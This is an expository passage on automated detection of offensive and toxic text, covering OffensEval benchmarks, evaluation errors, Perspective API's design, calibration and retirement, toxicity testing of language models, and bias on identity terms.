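Training adjusts the new weights $W$ and $b$ and, more slowly, all the pretrained weights. In Ren and colleagues' setup, the new layer changed five times as fast as the rest, which helps preserve what the network had already learned. They also made errors on the rarer label count more. If there are twice as many acceptable tweets as offensive ones, an error on an offensive tweet counts double. They ran all this on a single consumer graphics card.

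### The OffensEval competitions

OffensEval 2019 compared the older methods with fine-tuned transformers on the same tweets. The organisers supplied 13,240 labelled tweets for training and 860 for testing (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 6*). Entrants had to classify each tweet as offensive or not, and untargeted swearing counted as offensive. The score was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and non-offensive tweets.

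| System | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Call every tweet acceptable | 0.42 |
| Support vector machine | 0.69 |
| Recurrent network | 0.75 |
| Convolutional network | 0.80 |
| Winning entry, fine-tuned BERT | 0.83 |

Seven of the top ten teams used BERT, although only about 8% of all teams did. The winners kept its default settings, cut each tweet at 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and went through the training data twice. BERT's lead over the convolutional network is less certain than its lead over the support vector machine, because only 240 of the test tweets were offensive.

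The gap between old and new methods was much wider on OffensEval than on the Wikipedia comments. The tasks differ, but one plausible reason is that OffensEval had far fewer labeled examples, so pretraining helped more.

Older methods still won occasionally. The winning system in another part of OffensEval 2019, on detecting whether an offensive tweet had a target, used a keyword filter. Zampieri, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) report in *OffensEval 2023* that support vector machines won HatEval, a 2019 contest on hate speech against women and migrants.

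In OffensEval 2020, the best English score rose from 0.83 to 0.92. The organisers credited a new collection of nine million tweets that four older models had labelled automatically. But the winning team ignored the labels and used only the tweets' text for further pretraining. The new test was probably also easier, because the organisers used the automatic labels to choose its tweets and checked only the offensive ones by hand. The higher score is therefore not a reliable measure of progress.

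Newer transformers have since replaced BERT in most research, and large language models can classify text without fine-tuning. When Zampieri and colleagues tried six openly available language models from 2022 and 2023 on the OffensEval tests, most did worse than the best fine-tuned entries. All six were small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's models.

### One model for many languages

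Large platforms have users who write in many languages, but most of their labels are usually in a few. A multilingual transformer uses one set of weights to learn from unlabelled text in all its languages, so labels in one language can help with another. A platform can then train and maintain a single model instead of one for each language. *Jigsaw Toxic Comment Kaggle*, a participant's notes, describes a later competition in which Jigsaw tested this idea. The competition covered seven languages, and the main training comments were in English.

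OffensEval 2020 had labelled data in five languages. A team called Galileo fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from Facebook, on all five at once (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020, *SemEval-2020 Task 12*).

| Language | Training texts | Best score | Galileo's score | Galileo's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,089,140 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 3 |
| Arabic | 8,000 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 3 |
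| Greek | 8,743 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 2 |
| Turkish | 31,756 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 1 |
| Danish | 2,961 | 0.812 | 0.802 | 2 |

One approach came within a point of the best system in every language. The scores don't show which languages are easiest to moderate, because the organisers collected the texts in different ways. The Arabic tweets all contained at least two words used for addressing someone, some of the Greek ones came from searches for insults, and the Turkish ones were close to a random sample. The Danish test set contained only 41 offensive comments.

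### How errors in testing inflated the scores

By 2018, some neural classifiers seemed to have almost solved hate speech detection. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two recurrent networks with macro F1 scores above 0.93, both trained on the tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled as racist, sexist or neither.

Both studies had accidentally let test data into training. In the earlier one, Badjatiya and colleagues had learned their word vectors from all the labelled tweets, including those later used for testing. In the other, Agrawal and Awekar had tried to correct the shortage of hateful tweets by including each one three times. Copying rare examples is a normal technique, but they did it before dividing the tweets into training and test sets. If 15% of the tweets go into the test set, a hateful tweet there has a 98% chance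 of having an identical copy in the training set, which the network could memorise.

Arango and colleagues fixed both errors and then ran two harder tests. In one, no author appeared in both the training and test sets. In the other, the networks classified tweets from HatEval. The last two rows of the table combine racism and sexism into a single hateful category.

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues' network | Agrawal and Awekar's network |
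|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Errors fixed | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| HatEval tweets | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Authors absent from training | 0.44 | 0.35 |

On HatEval, both networks found only about 13% of the hateful tweets. The score for new authors was low because two people had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy collection. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that recognised only those two people's tweets would score 0.87. A network can partly do this by learning an author's favourite topics and phrases.

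To widen the range of authors in the collection, the researchers kept at most 250 tweets per author in each category and added hateful tweets by other people. The two networks now had about half as many training tweets, but their F1 for hateful tweets on HatEval rose from around 0.21 to 0.53 and 0.62. Much of the improvement came from flagging more tweets, though. More than half the flags were wrong, and flagging every tweet would have produced an F1 of 0.59. The wider range of authors clearly helped, but the networks were still poor at recognising hate in HatEval.

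### Why fine-tuned transformers also lose accuracy

Performance still dropped between collections after researchers switched to transformers. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on the OffensEval 2019 tweets, then tested it on MLMA, a collection of messages in English, French and Arabic. The top row of the table shows results for a program that flags everything, which are calculated from the share of offensive messages in each test set.

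| Training | OffensEval, English | MLMA, English | MLMA, French | MLMA, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, flag everything | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| OffensEval tweets only | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Then all MLMA training messages, mixed with old tweets | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Without new labels, the transformer did worse on MLMA than a program that flags every message. Most of the drop also occurred in English, the language of its training data, so translation can't be the main problem. MLMA was collected by searching for words about people's identities, and many of its messages contain prejudice without swearing. OffensEval had more direct insults and profanity. The macro F1 scores on the two datasets are also harder to compare because about 88% of the English MLMA messages were offensive, compared with 28% of the OffensEval test tweets.

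Collecting messages by keyword causes problems even when the labels are accurate. The collection misses abuse that contains none of the search terms, so a classifier isn't trained to recognise it. Researchers also choose different terms, and a classifier can learn the topics that happened to be common in one search. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that separates these differences in topic from differences in the definition of abuse. They also cite a comparison of four English collections in which macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points, so some pairs of collections are far more compatible than others.

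Newer models and training data have improved results. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a transformer, DeBERTa-v3, trained on artificial examples of hate speech. Its F1 was 0.71 on one outside test and 0.90 on another. These scores are far better than those of the 2018 networks, but an operator still couldn't predict from the higher one how the model would do elsewhere. Even a good average on such tests doesn't show how a model handles ordinary traffic. *HateDay* (2024), a study based on a representative day of Twitter posts, described performance in real settings as "largely unknown".

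### Implicit hate

Prejudice without an obvious insult is still difficult to detect. "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" uses only ordinary words and has the calm tone of a harmless opinion. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites evidence that transformers represent open hate distinctively but place implicit hate close to harmless text. A classifier that uses these representations to separate hateful from harmless text will miss much of the implicit hate.

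In Bangla, a model that did well on standard tests became much less accurate on implicit hate with sarcasm or emojis, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Larger models may help, since *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that they transferred better between implicit hate datasets, although smaller ones could process messages faster.

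Researchers also study implicit hate less often than its difficulty warrants. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. More than half used transformers or large language models, but only 30% fully addressed implicit hate.

### Cost and control

A bag-of-words classifier adds up a few dozen weights for a typical comment, while BERT's smaller version has about 110 million weights and uses most of them for every comment. Many sites can still afford to run it, and Ren and colleagues argue that compact transformers suit services that must score every post, because large language models cost much more per message. Vergani summarises a review in which fewer than half the studies reported computing costs, so it is hard to judge whether a small gain in accuracy is worth the expense.

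BERT has no single weight for a word's toxicity, so an operator who wants to correct a mistake usually has to add labelled examples and retrain the model, which can worsen its performance on other text. When Ren and colleagues continued training their model on just 500 English messages from MLMA, its average score on the OffensEval tweets fell from 0.80 to 0.44. Three repetitions with different messages gave scores of 0.25, 0.37 and 0.69. Mixing old examples with the new ones limited the loss to about four points, but the operator has to keep the old data.

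Pretraining also introduces associations that nobody chose. If people on the web often write "gay" near insults, the word's vector may reflect that before annotators label any comments.

### The six test comments

The table compares averaged word vectors with a fine-tuned transformer. The vectors here include only words with their normal spellings.

| Comment | Careful human | Averaged word vectors | Fine-tuned transformer |
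|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| "You are not an idiot" | Leave up | Flag | Leave up, given enough negated examples |
| "Your brain is a bowl of jello" | Flag | Leave up | Flag, given enough similar insults |
| "I am a gay man" | Leave up | Depends on the training data | Depends on the training data |
| "I live in Scunthorpe" | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up |
| "You are an 1d10t" | Flag | Leave up | Flag, given enough similar disguises |

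The transformer is the only detector so far that could get all six right. For the jello insult, it can use the pattern of the whole sentence, which compares a stranger's brain to food. If the labelled comments include "Your head is full of porridge", the network may treat "Your brain is a bowl of jello" as similar, even though they share few words.

It has no such advantage with "1d10t", which it splits into short pieces that carry little meaning on their own. The rest of the sentence is a clue, since "You are an" often comes before an insult, but it also comes before "artist" and "engineer".

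## Perspective API and the single toxicity score

Most neural toxicity classifiers were only described in research papers or used inside large companies, but outside websites and researchers could use Perspective API for free. Its toxicity score became the standard measure of abusive language, first in comments and then in language model output.

### From comment sections to research

Rieder and Skop trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. The team concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations and that human moderators do the job well but can't keep up with the volume.

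Jigsaw launched Perspective API in February 2017. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, moderators at *The New York Times* read an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication. The newspaper could therefore open only about 10% of its articles to comments. It later tripled the number of open articles, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*.

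Each publisher decided what to do with the scores. The *Times* used a program that let moderators act on all comments within a range of scores at once, for example by approving every comment below a certain score. The Spanish newspaper *El País* warned commenters before they posted. A browser extension called Tune let readers hide toxic comments for themselves. Rieder and Skop note that Jigsaw advised against moderating without human review and against using the scores to judge a person's character.

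Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Its later retrospective gives a figure of almost two billion a day, from more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages. Researchers also had good reason to use the service, which was free, answered in about a tenth of a second, and came from a Google unit that had worked with Wikipedia's parent organisation. Hartmann and colleagues add that each study using Perspective made later studies more likely to use it, because researchers wanted results they could compare with earlier ones.

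### What goes in and what comes out

A website sends Perspective a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute it requests. The main attribute is toxicity, and the others include insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and severe toxicity. Severe toxicity uses the same crowd ratings as toxicity but is meant to pick out only "very toxic" comments. Researchers have mostly used the toxicity score alone and converted it to a yes-or-no label.

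The service has no information about who wrote the text, whom it addresses or what came before it. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that it scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from the published documentation. An insult after that point would have had no effect on the score.

Adding context would not necessarily have made the scores more accurate. In one study listed on Jigsaw's research page, seeing the previous comment changed some people's judgements, but giving it to classifiers did not improve their accuracy.

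### From word vectors to bytes

Jigsaw's early experiments used the simple statistical classifiers that Wulczyn and colleagues tested on Wikipedia comments. The production version replaced these with word vectors and a neural network. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a convolutional network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *Times* and other news sites, with an AUC of 0.97. The sixth version came out in August 2018, and three years later Rieder and Skop could find no newer one.

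Jigsaw had trained a separate model for each language, which worked badly for comments that mixed two of them. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a single multilingual replacement. It is a Charformer, a transformer that has no fixed vocabulary and learns for itself how to group characters:

1. The program converts the text into bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and gives each byte a vector. An English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three.
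2. It divides the text into blocks of one byte, then again into blocks of two, three and four, and computes a vector for every block.
3. It scores each block and, at each position, turns the scores of the four blocks there into weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the four block vectors at each position, multiplied by their weights.
5. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence, and passes the result to an ordinary transformer.

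In symbols, step 4 is

$$\hat{x}_i = \sum_{b=1}^{4} p_{b,i}\, x_{b,i}$$

where $x_{b,i}$ is the vector of the block of size $b$ at position $i$ and $p_{b,i}$ is its weight. If the whole text were "idiot", the third letter would belong to the blocks "i", "io", "idi" and "idio". Training can raise the weight of whichever block is most useful. The same procedure works for emojis, misspellings and any alphabet, and the program never has to guess the language.

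Jigsaw pretrained the model on web pages and about 4.6 billion messages from online forums and similar sources, including some that clients had sent to Perspective for scoring. The model learned to restore missing stretches of text, about 20 bytes long on average. Jigsaw then fine-tuned it on 38 million labelled records, mostly in English.

The table compares the AUCs of two sizes of the new model with those of the old service and two other transformers. "Mixed" means comments in which at least two languages each make up a quarter of the text.

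| Model | Weights | English | Russian | Average of 12 languages | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Perspective | – | 0.974 | 0.907 | – | 0.716 |
| Multilingual BERT, pretrained on comments | 235 million | 0.982 | 0.803 | 0.840 | 0.811 |
| mT5, a general multilingual model | 278 million | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.906 | 0.873 |
| Charformer, small | 102 million | 0.977 | 0.896 | 0.910 | 0.876 |
| Charformer, large | 268 million | 0.977 | 0.907 | 0.919 | 0.902 |

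The new design hardly changed the results in English or Russian, which the old service already covered, and BERT was slightly better in English. The improvement came from covering more languages. The comparison on comments that mix languages is a little unfair to the old service, which did not support some of those languages.

Jigsaw began using the larger model in December 2021 for ten new languages. Earlier candidates had been too inaccurate, too biased or too slow. The languages Perspective already supported kept their old models at first, so a French score and a Dutch score could come from quite different classifiers.

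### What a score of 0.8 means

Google's documentation says a score of 0.8 predicts that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, interpret the score as the probability that the comment is toxic, so a higher score means more certainty. If 60% of readers would object to a comment, the first interpretation gives a score of 0.6, while the second could give a score near 1, because it is almost certain that a majority would call the comment toxic.

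Both readings also depend on the comments Jigsaw used to set the scale. A network's raw output is not a probability, so Jigsaw adjusted it with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the share of toxic comments at each level of output. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw did this on a sample in which half the comments were toxic. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) interpret the main purpose of this adjustment as keeping 0.8 useful as a threshold when Jigsaw replaced the model.

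On a real site, far fewer than half the comments are toxic. If $s$ is the score and $r$ is the site's base rate, the odds that a comment is toxic become

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

In the half-toxic sample, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic. At a base rate of 1%, the formula multiplies those odds by 1/99, which lowers the probability to about 4%.

| Share of the site's comments that are toxic | Chance that a comment scoring exactly 0.8 is toxic |
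|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 4% |

The calculation assumes that the site's toxic and acceptable comments each resemble their counterparts in Jigsaw's sample. The same effect lowered the precision of the example detector in the first section from 98% when half the comments were toxic to 31% when 1% were.

Vidgen and colleagues measured the gap on tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They picked 1,000 tweets spread evenly across the range of scores and had five trained annotators label each one. If the scores had been probabilities, about 500 of the tweets would have been toxic. The strictest annotator labeled 103 as toxic and the most lenient labeled 12. A score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 20%. The half-toxic sample could explain this difference, by the formula above, if roughly a tenth of all the tweets were toxic. The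 annotators may also have been more tolerant than Jigsaw's.

The scores were much more reliable for ranking comments (AUC 0.90) than as absolute values. An operator who only wants to send the worst comments to a moderator can therefore use them as they are, but adding them up to estimate how much abuse a politician receives will give far too high a total.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, found the same bias in 3,460 comments on news stories from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Scores were too high on all three platforms, but by different amounts. A comment scoring 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter. They propose having people label a sample from each platform and fitting a new curve to each sample. Kumar and colleagues also found that only half their participants agreed with Perspective about content it had scored as 90% likely to be toxic.

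### A test for language models

Language models are trained on web pages and can reproduce the abuse in them. To measure how often this happens, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. For each prompt, each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scored them all.

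RealToxicityPrompts reported two results for each model: the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over the prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Across the five models, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3, this share was between 82% and 90% for toxic prompts and between 44% and 60% for non-toxic ones.

These figures sound worse than they are, because each prompt gives a model 25 chances to fail. If $p$ is the chance that one continuation is toxic, the chance of at least one among 25 is

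$$1 - (1 - p)^{25}$$

A result of 50% requires a $p$ of only 2.7%, if the chance is the same for every prompt. That rate is still too high for many products. *GLaM* (2021), which applies the same prompts to a later Google model, describes even one toxic suggestion in 100 as a likely problem.

Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Banning the words on the list that Google had used to clean C4 lowered GPT-2's result on harmless prompts from 48% to 43%, while further training on text that Perspective scored as non-toxic lowered it to 23%.

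To check Perspective itself, three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts, which were unlike the comments it had been trained on. Welbl and colleagues point out that cutting every continuation at 20 tokens can also split a harmless word and leave "ass" at the end, a new version of the Scunthorpe problem.

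The test spread quickly. In Tech Brew's 2023 interview *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman calls it the standard evaluation for toxicity and names Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among its users. Jigsaw's engineers sometimes saw sudden jumps in requests. OODA Loop quotes Vasserman explaining that companies would arrive with "millions or billions" of texts and want them all scored within a day or a week.

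### Filtering the training text

Developers also used Perspective to remove toxic pages from training data. To test this, Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The last two columns show the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
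|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Filtering worked by this measure, but it wasted a lot of training data. Only 0.6% of the documents in C4 scored 0.5 or more, so nearly everything the filters removed was text that Perspective rated as probably harmless. Checking the model's output was more effective. When the researchers kept all the training data but generated up to four continuations per prompt, stopping if a separate BERT classifier scored one below 0.01, the result on harmless prompts fell from 44% to 5%.

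Human raters agreed that these methods made the models less toxic, but after the strongest measures they often disagreed with the remaining high scores. The base rate is again a likely reason, because once a model rarely writes anything toxic, false positives make up a larger share of the texts Perspective flags. Pushing the score down further then mostly trains the model to avoid harmless text.

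Some groups lose more of this harmless text than others. Welbl and colleagues found that their methods made models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups or in those groups' dialects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, similarly report that models became worse at handling African American English and mentions of minorities. They blame misleading patterns in the toxicity data, which can make a dialect or a group's name look like a sign of abuse. Vasserman likewise warned developers that it is "easy to overdo it" and that a model may end up unable to talk about some identities.

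A toxicity test can't reveal this damage. A model that never mentions gay people will do well on it, especially if developers used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the output.

### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. It announced some updates but told users that it couldn't announce them all, and users couldn't go back to an earlier version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the consequences by sending old texts to the service again.

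The RealToxicityPrompts collection had 21,744 toxic prompts when it came out in 2020. In February 2023, Perspective scored only 11,676 of the same prompts as toxic. That is a fall of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%. Many of the changes were improvements:

| Start of the text | Score in 2020 | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" | 0.87 | 0.01 |
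| "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| "Are you developing an IoT product" | 0.78 | 0.02 |

In the other direction, 232 prompts were reclassified as toxic. Those whose scores changed most included unusual spellings and compounds of swear words, which the older model had missed.

Improving a classifier helps moderators but makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. HELM, a public benchmark that covered 37 language models at the time, kept the scores each model had received when it joined. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking, though the least toxic models hardly moved. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models were so close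 together that this small change moved it 12 places, which is a reason to distrust fine distinctions in the ranking even without retraining.

Research on making models less toxic had a more serious problem, because researchers often scored their own method with the current version of Perspective but copied rivals' scores from older papers. Newer versions generally gave lower scores, which unfairly favored the new method. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of one method, UDDIA, a few months later, its average highest score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They also rescored rival methods, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in the original paper.

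Wu and Resnick noticed a sudden drop in scores in May 2022, possibly because the new multilingual model had reached English, though they don't identify the cause. They used human labels to fit a separate curve to each version, and their toxicity estimates then stayed fairly steady across the change. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of rescoring every text in a comparison on the same date.

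### The closure and the case against a single standard

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so rescoring will soon be impossible. It will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw explains, "As AI capabilities evolve, we are setting our sights on new challenges", and adds that demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen.

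Hartmann and colleagues used the closure to ask whether Perspective had ever been suitable as a scientific standard. They found 241 papers that used or studied it. Apart from 18 general critiques, they sorted the papers by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Evaluating it, or comparing other classifiers with it | 83 |
| Testing the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
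| Filtering training data | 29 |

In the last three groups, 140 papers in all, researchers relied on the score instead of testing it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that nobody had shown it was valid for this purpose. When Perspective did well on a test of toxicity, the test's labels usually came from the same annotation scheme as its training data, so the result showed only that Perspective had learned the scheme. Other papers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility, which are not the same as toxicity. In one study of tweets by members of the US Congress, the F1 score for incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

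They also object to researchers using Perspective both to label training data for classifiers and text-generation methods and to evaluate the results. A model that copied Perspective's mistakes would do better in that evaluation than one that corrected them.

The case against relying on Perspective's scores is strong when they are used to show small differences between models or to support any claim about how models treat minorities. It is weaker for rough comparisons. Welbl and colleagues found that human ratings generally rose and fell with Perspective's scores across the methods they tested, which is some evidence of validity, though from a single family of models. Hartmann and colleagues call their work a position paper and ran no new accuracy tests.

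They also give Jigsaw considerable credit. It published descriptions of its models, advice on thresholds, large collections of labelled comments and tests that exposed its models' bias, including false alarms on sentences such as "I am a gay man". It then ran a public competition to reduce that bias. On realistic data, Perspective detected hate speech better than academic models did, though still very poorly. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw's openness partly explains the long list of known faults, since outsiders can't examine most of Perspective's commercial competitors as closely.

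A released dataset preserves Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. Researchers can use it to check old results, but not to score new text. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but researchers who switch to it could face the same problems again because they would depend on one company, which can change the model behind its "latest" label.

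## False alarms on identity terms, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech

Early toxicity classifiers gave a high score to the harmless comment "I am a gay man." Jigsaw's researchers traced the error to the training comments, where "gay" appeared so often in abuse that the classifiers treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Every detector since the keyword list has depended on its training data to score such comments.

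### How a group's name becomes evidence

Naive Bayes, which weighs each word by how much more common it is in toxic comments, shows the mechanism most clearly. Take the same 1,000 labelled comments as before, 100 of them toxic. Suppose "gay" occurs in 8 of the toxic comments (8%) and 18 of the other 900 (2%), a likelihood ratio of 4. The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{8/100}{18/900} = \frac{4}{9}, \qquad P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{4}{13} \approx 31\%$$

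If the other words in "I am a gay man" are equally common in toxic and acceptable comments, the word "gay" raises the sentence's estimated probability of being toxic from 10% to 31%, even though 18 of the 26 comments containing "gay" are acceptable.

With a score of 31%, the comment would stay up at a removal threshold of 50%, but a second identity term could get it removed. If "lesbian" also has a ratio of 4, a comment with both words has odds of 16 to 9, or 64%. Neural networks made similar mistakes. Slides that Jigsaw presented at Data Council, a technology conference, list a toxicity score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for a plain definition of a Muslim. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe classifiers that labeled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight"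 non-toxic.

### Jigsaw's repair

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues looked for this imbalance in 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Share of comments with the term that were toxic |
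|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

These percentages are rough because the published figures are rounded, but the imbalance for "gay" was much worse than in the worked example. A naive Bayes classifier trained on these comments would probably flag "I am a gay man" at a threshold of 50%.

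Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional network, which can take neighbouring words into account. But a network learns to do this only if ignoring those words causes errors in training, and treating "gay" as an insult causes hardly any errors when few acceptable comments contain the word.

The researchers added harmless text containing the affected terms until the toxic share for each term matched the share for the whole collection. In the worked example, 8 toxic and 18 acceptable comments contained "gay", so the designer would add 54 acceptable ones to reach a total of 80 and a toxic share of 10%. The researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. They checked 1,000 and confirmed this for 99.5%. Because toxic comments tend to be short, the researchers balanced short and long texts separately.

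To test the repair, the researchers wrote sentence templates and filled them with about 50 identity terms, producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is acceptable with any term, while "I hate all [term]" is always toxic. For each term, they measured how far the false positive rate differed from the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total would be zero for a classifier that treats every term alike.

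The repair reduced this total by 29% and a similar total for false negatives by 16%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen Wikipedia passages instead raised the first total by 5%, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the AUC (the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than an acceptable one) went from 0.960 before the repair to 0.959 after it.

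Dixon and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site deletes comments that score above a threshold, the bias makes it harder to discuss gay people there. If moderators check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments that mention gay people may appear sooner than other harmless comments.

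### How a good average can hide a failure

An AUC for a whole collection says little about comments that mention a small group. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to 120 comments:

| | Acceptable | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of gay people | 95 comments, each scoring 0.1 | 18 comments, each scoring 0.6 |
| Mention of gay people | 5 comments, each scoring 0.7 | 2 comments, each scoring 0.9 |

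At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches all 20 toxic comments and has a false positive rate of 5%. But the five acceptable comments it wrongly flags include every acceptable comment about gay people, and no others. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would clear those five but also let through 18 of the toxic comments.

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues proposed three AUCs that expose such failures. They use "subgroup" for the comments that mention a given identity group and "background" for all other comments.

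| Measure | Toxic comments used | Acceptable comments used | Pairs in the right order | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | All | All | 1,910 of 2,000 | 0.955 |
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | 0 of 90 | 0 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | 190 of 190 | 1 |

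A low BPSN AUC means false positives are likely for the group, and a low BNSP AUC means false negatives are likely. The subgroup AUC is perfect here because the classifier scores attacks on gay people higher than harmless mentions of them, even though it scores both too high.

Borkan and colleagues tested the first version of Perspective on the template sentences and found this pattern. They compared that version with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with the added harmless text.

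| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about someone else. The sixth version was much better, but judging by another of the paper's measures, a harmless sentence with "gay" still outscored a harmless sentence about another group 97% of the time, down from 98%. The changes lowered the scores enough to put most harmless sentences below the toxic ones, which is what matters to a site that uses a score threshold.

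Results on real comments were less encouraging. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from online forums and had crowd workers label 450,000 of them by the groups they mentioned. On comments under 100 characters, the sixth version did better for most groups, but not for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. Across comments of all lengths, results hardly changed between versions, though longer comments had shown less bias to begin with.

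### What the repair can cost

In the same collection, 28% of comments that mentioned gay people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The word "gay" is therefore evidence of toxicity on these forums, and a classifier that ignores it loses some information.

The worked example shows how this can reduce recall. Suppose an attack contains "gay" and one other suspicious word with a likelihood ratio of 3. Before the repair, the odds that it is toxic are 12 to 9, a probability of 57%, and the classifier flags it. Once harmless examples have brought the ratio for "gay" down to about 1, the odds fall to 3 to 9, or 25%, and the classifier misses the attack. A classifier could avoid this loss by using context well, but not by adding up word weights.

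Dixon and colleagues saw almost no loss in overall performance, but their test was not very sensitive to this problem. If "gay" was as common in the 31,866 test comments as in the training data, only about 160 of them contained it. Their total for false negatives shows that these errors became more evenly spread across terms, which could happen even if the classifier missed more abuse overall.

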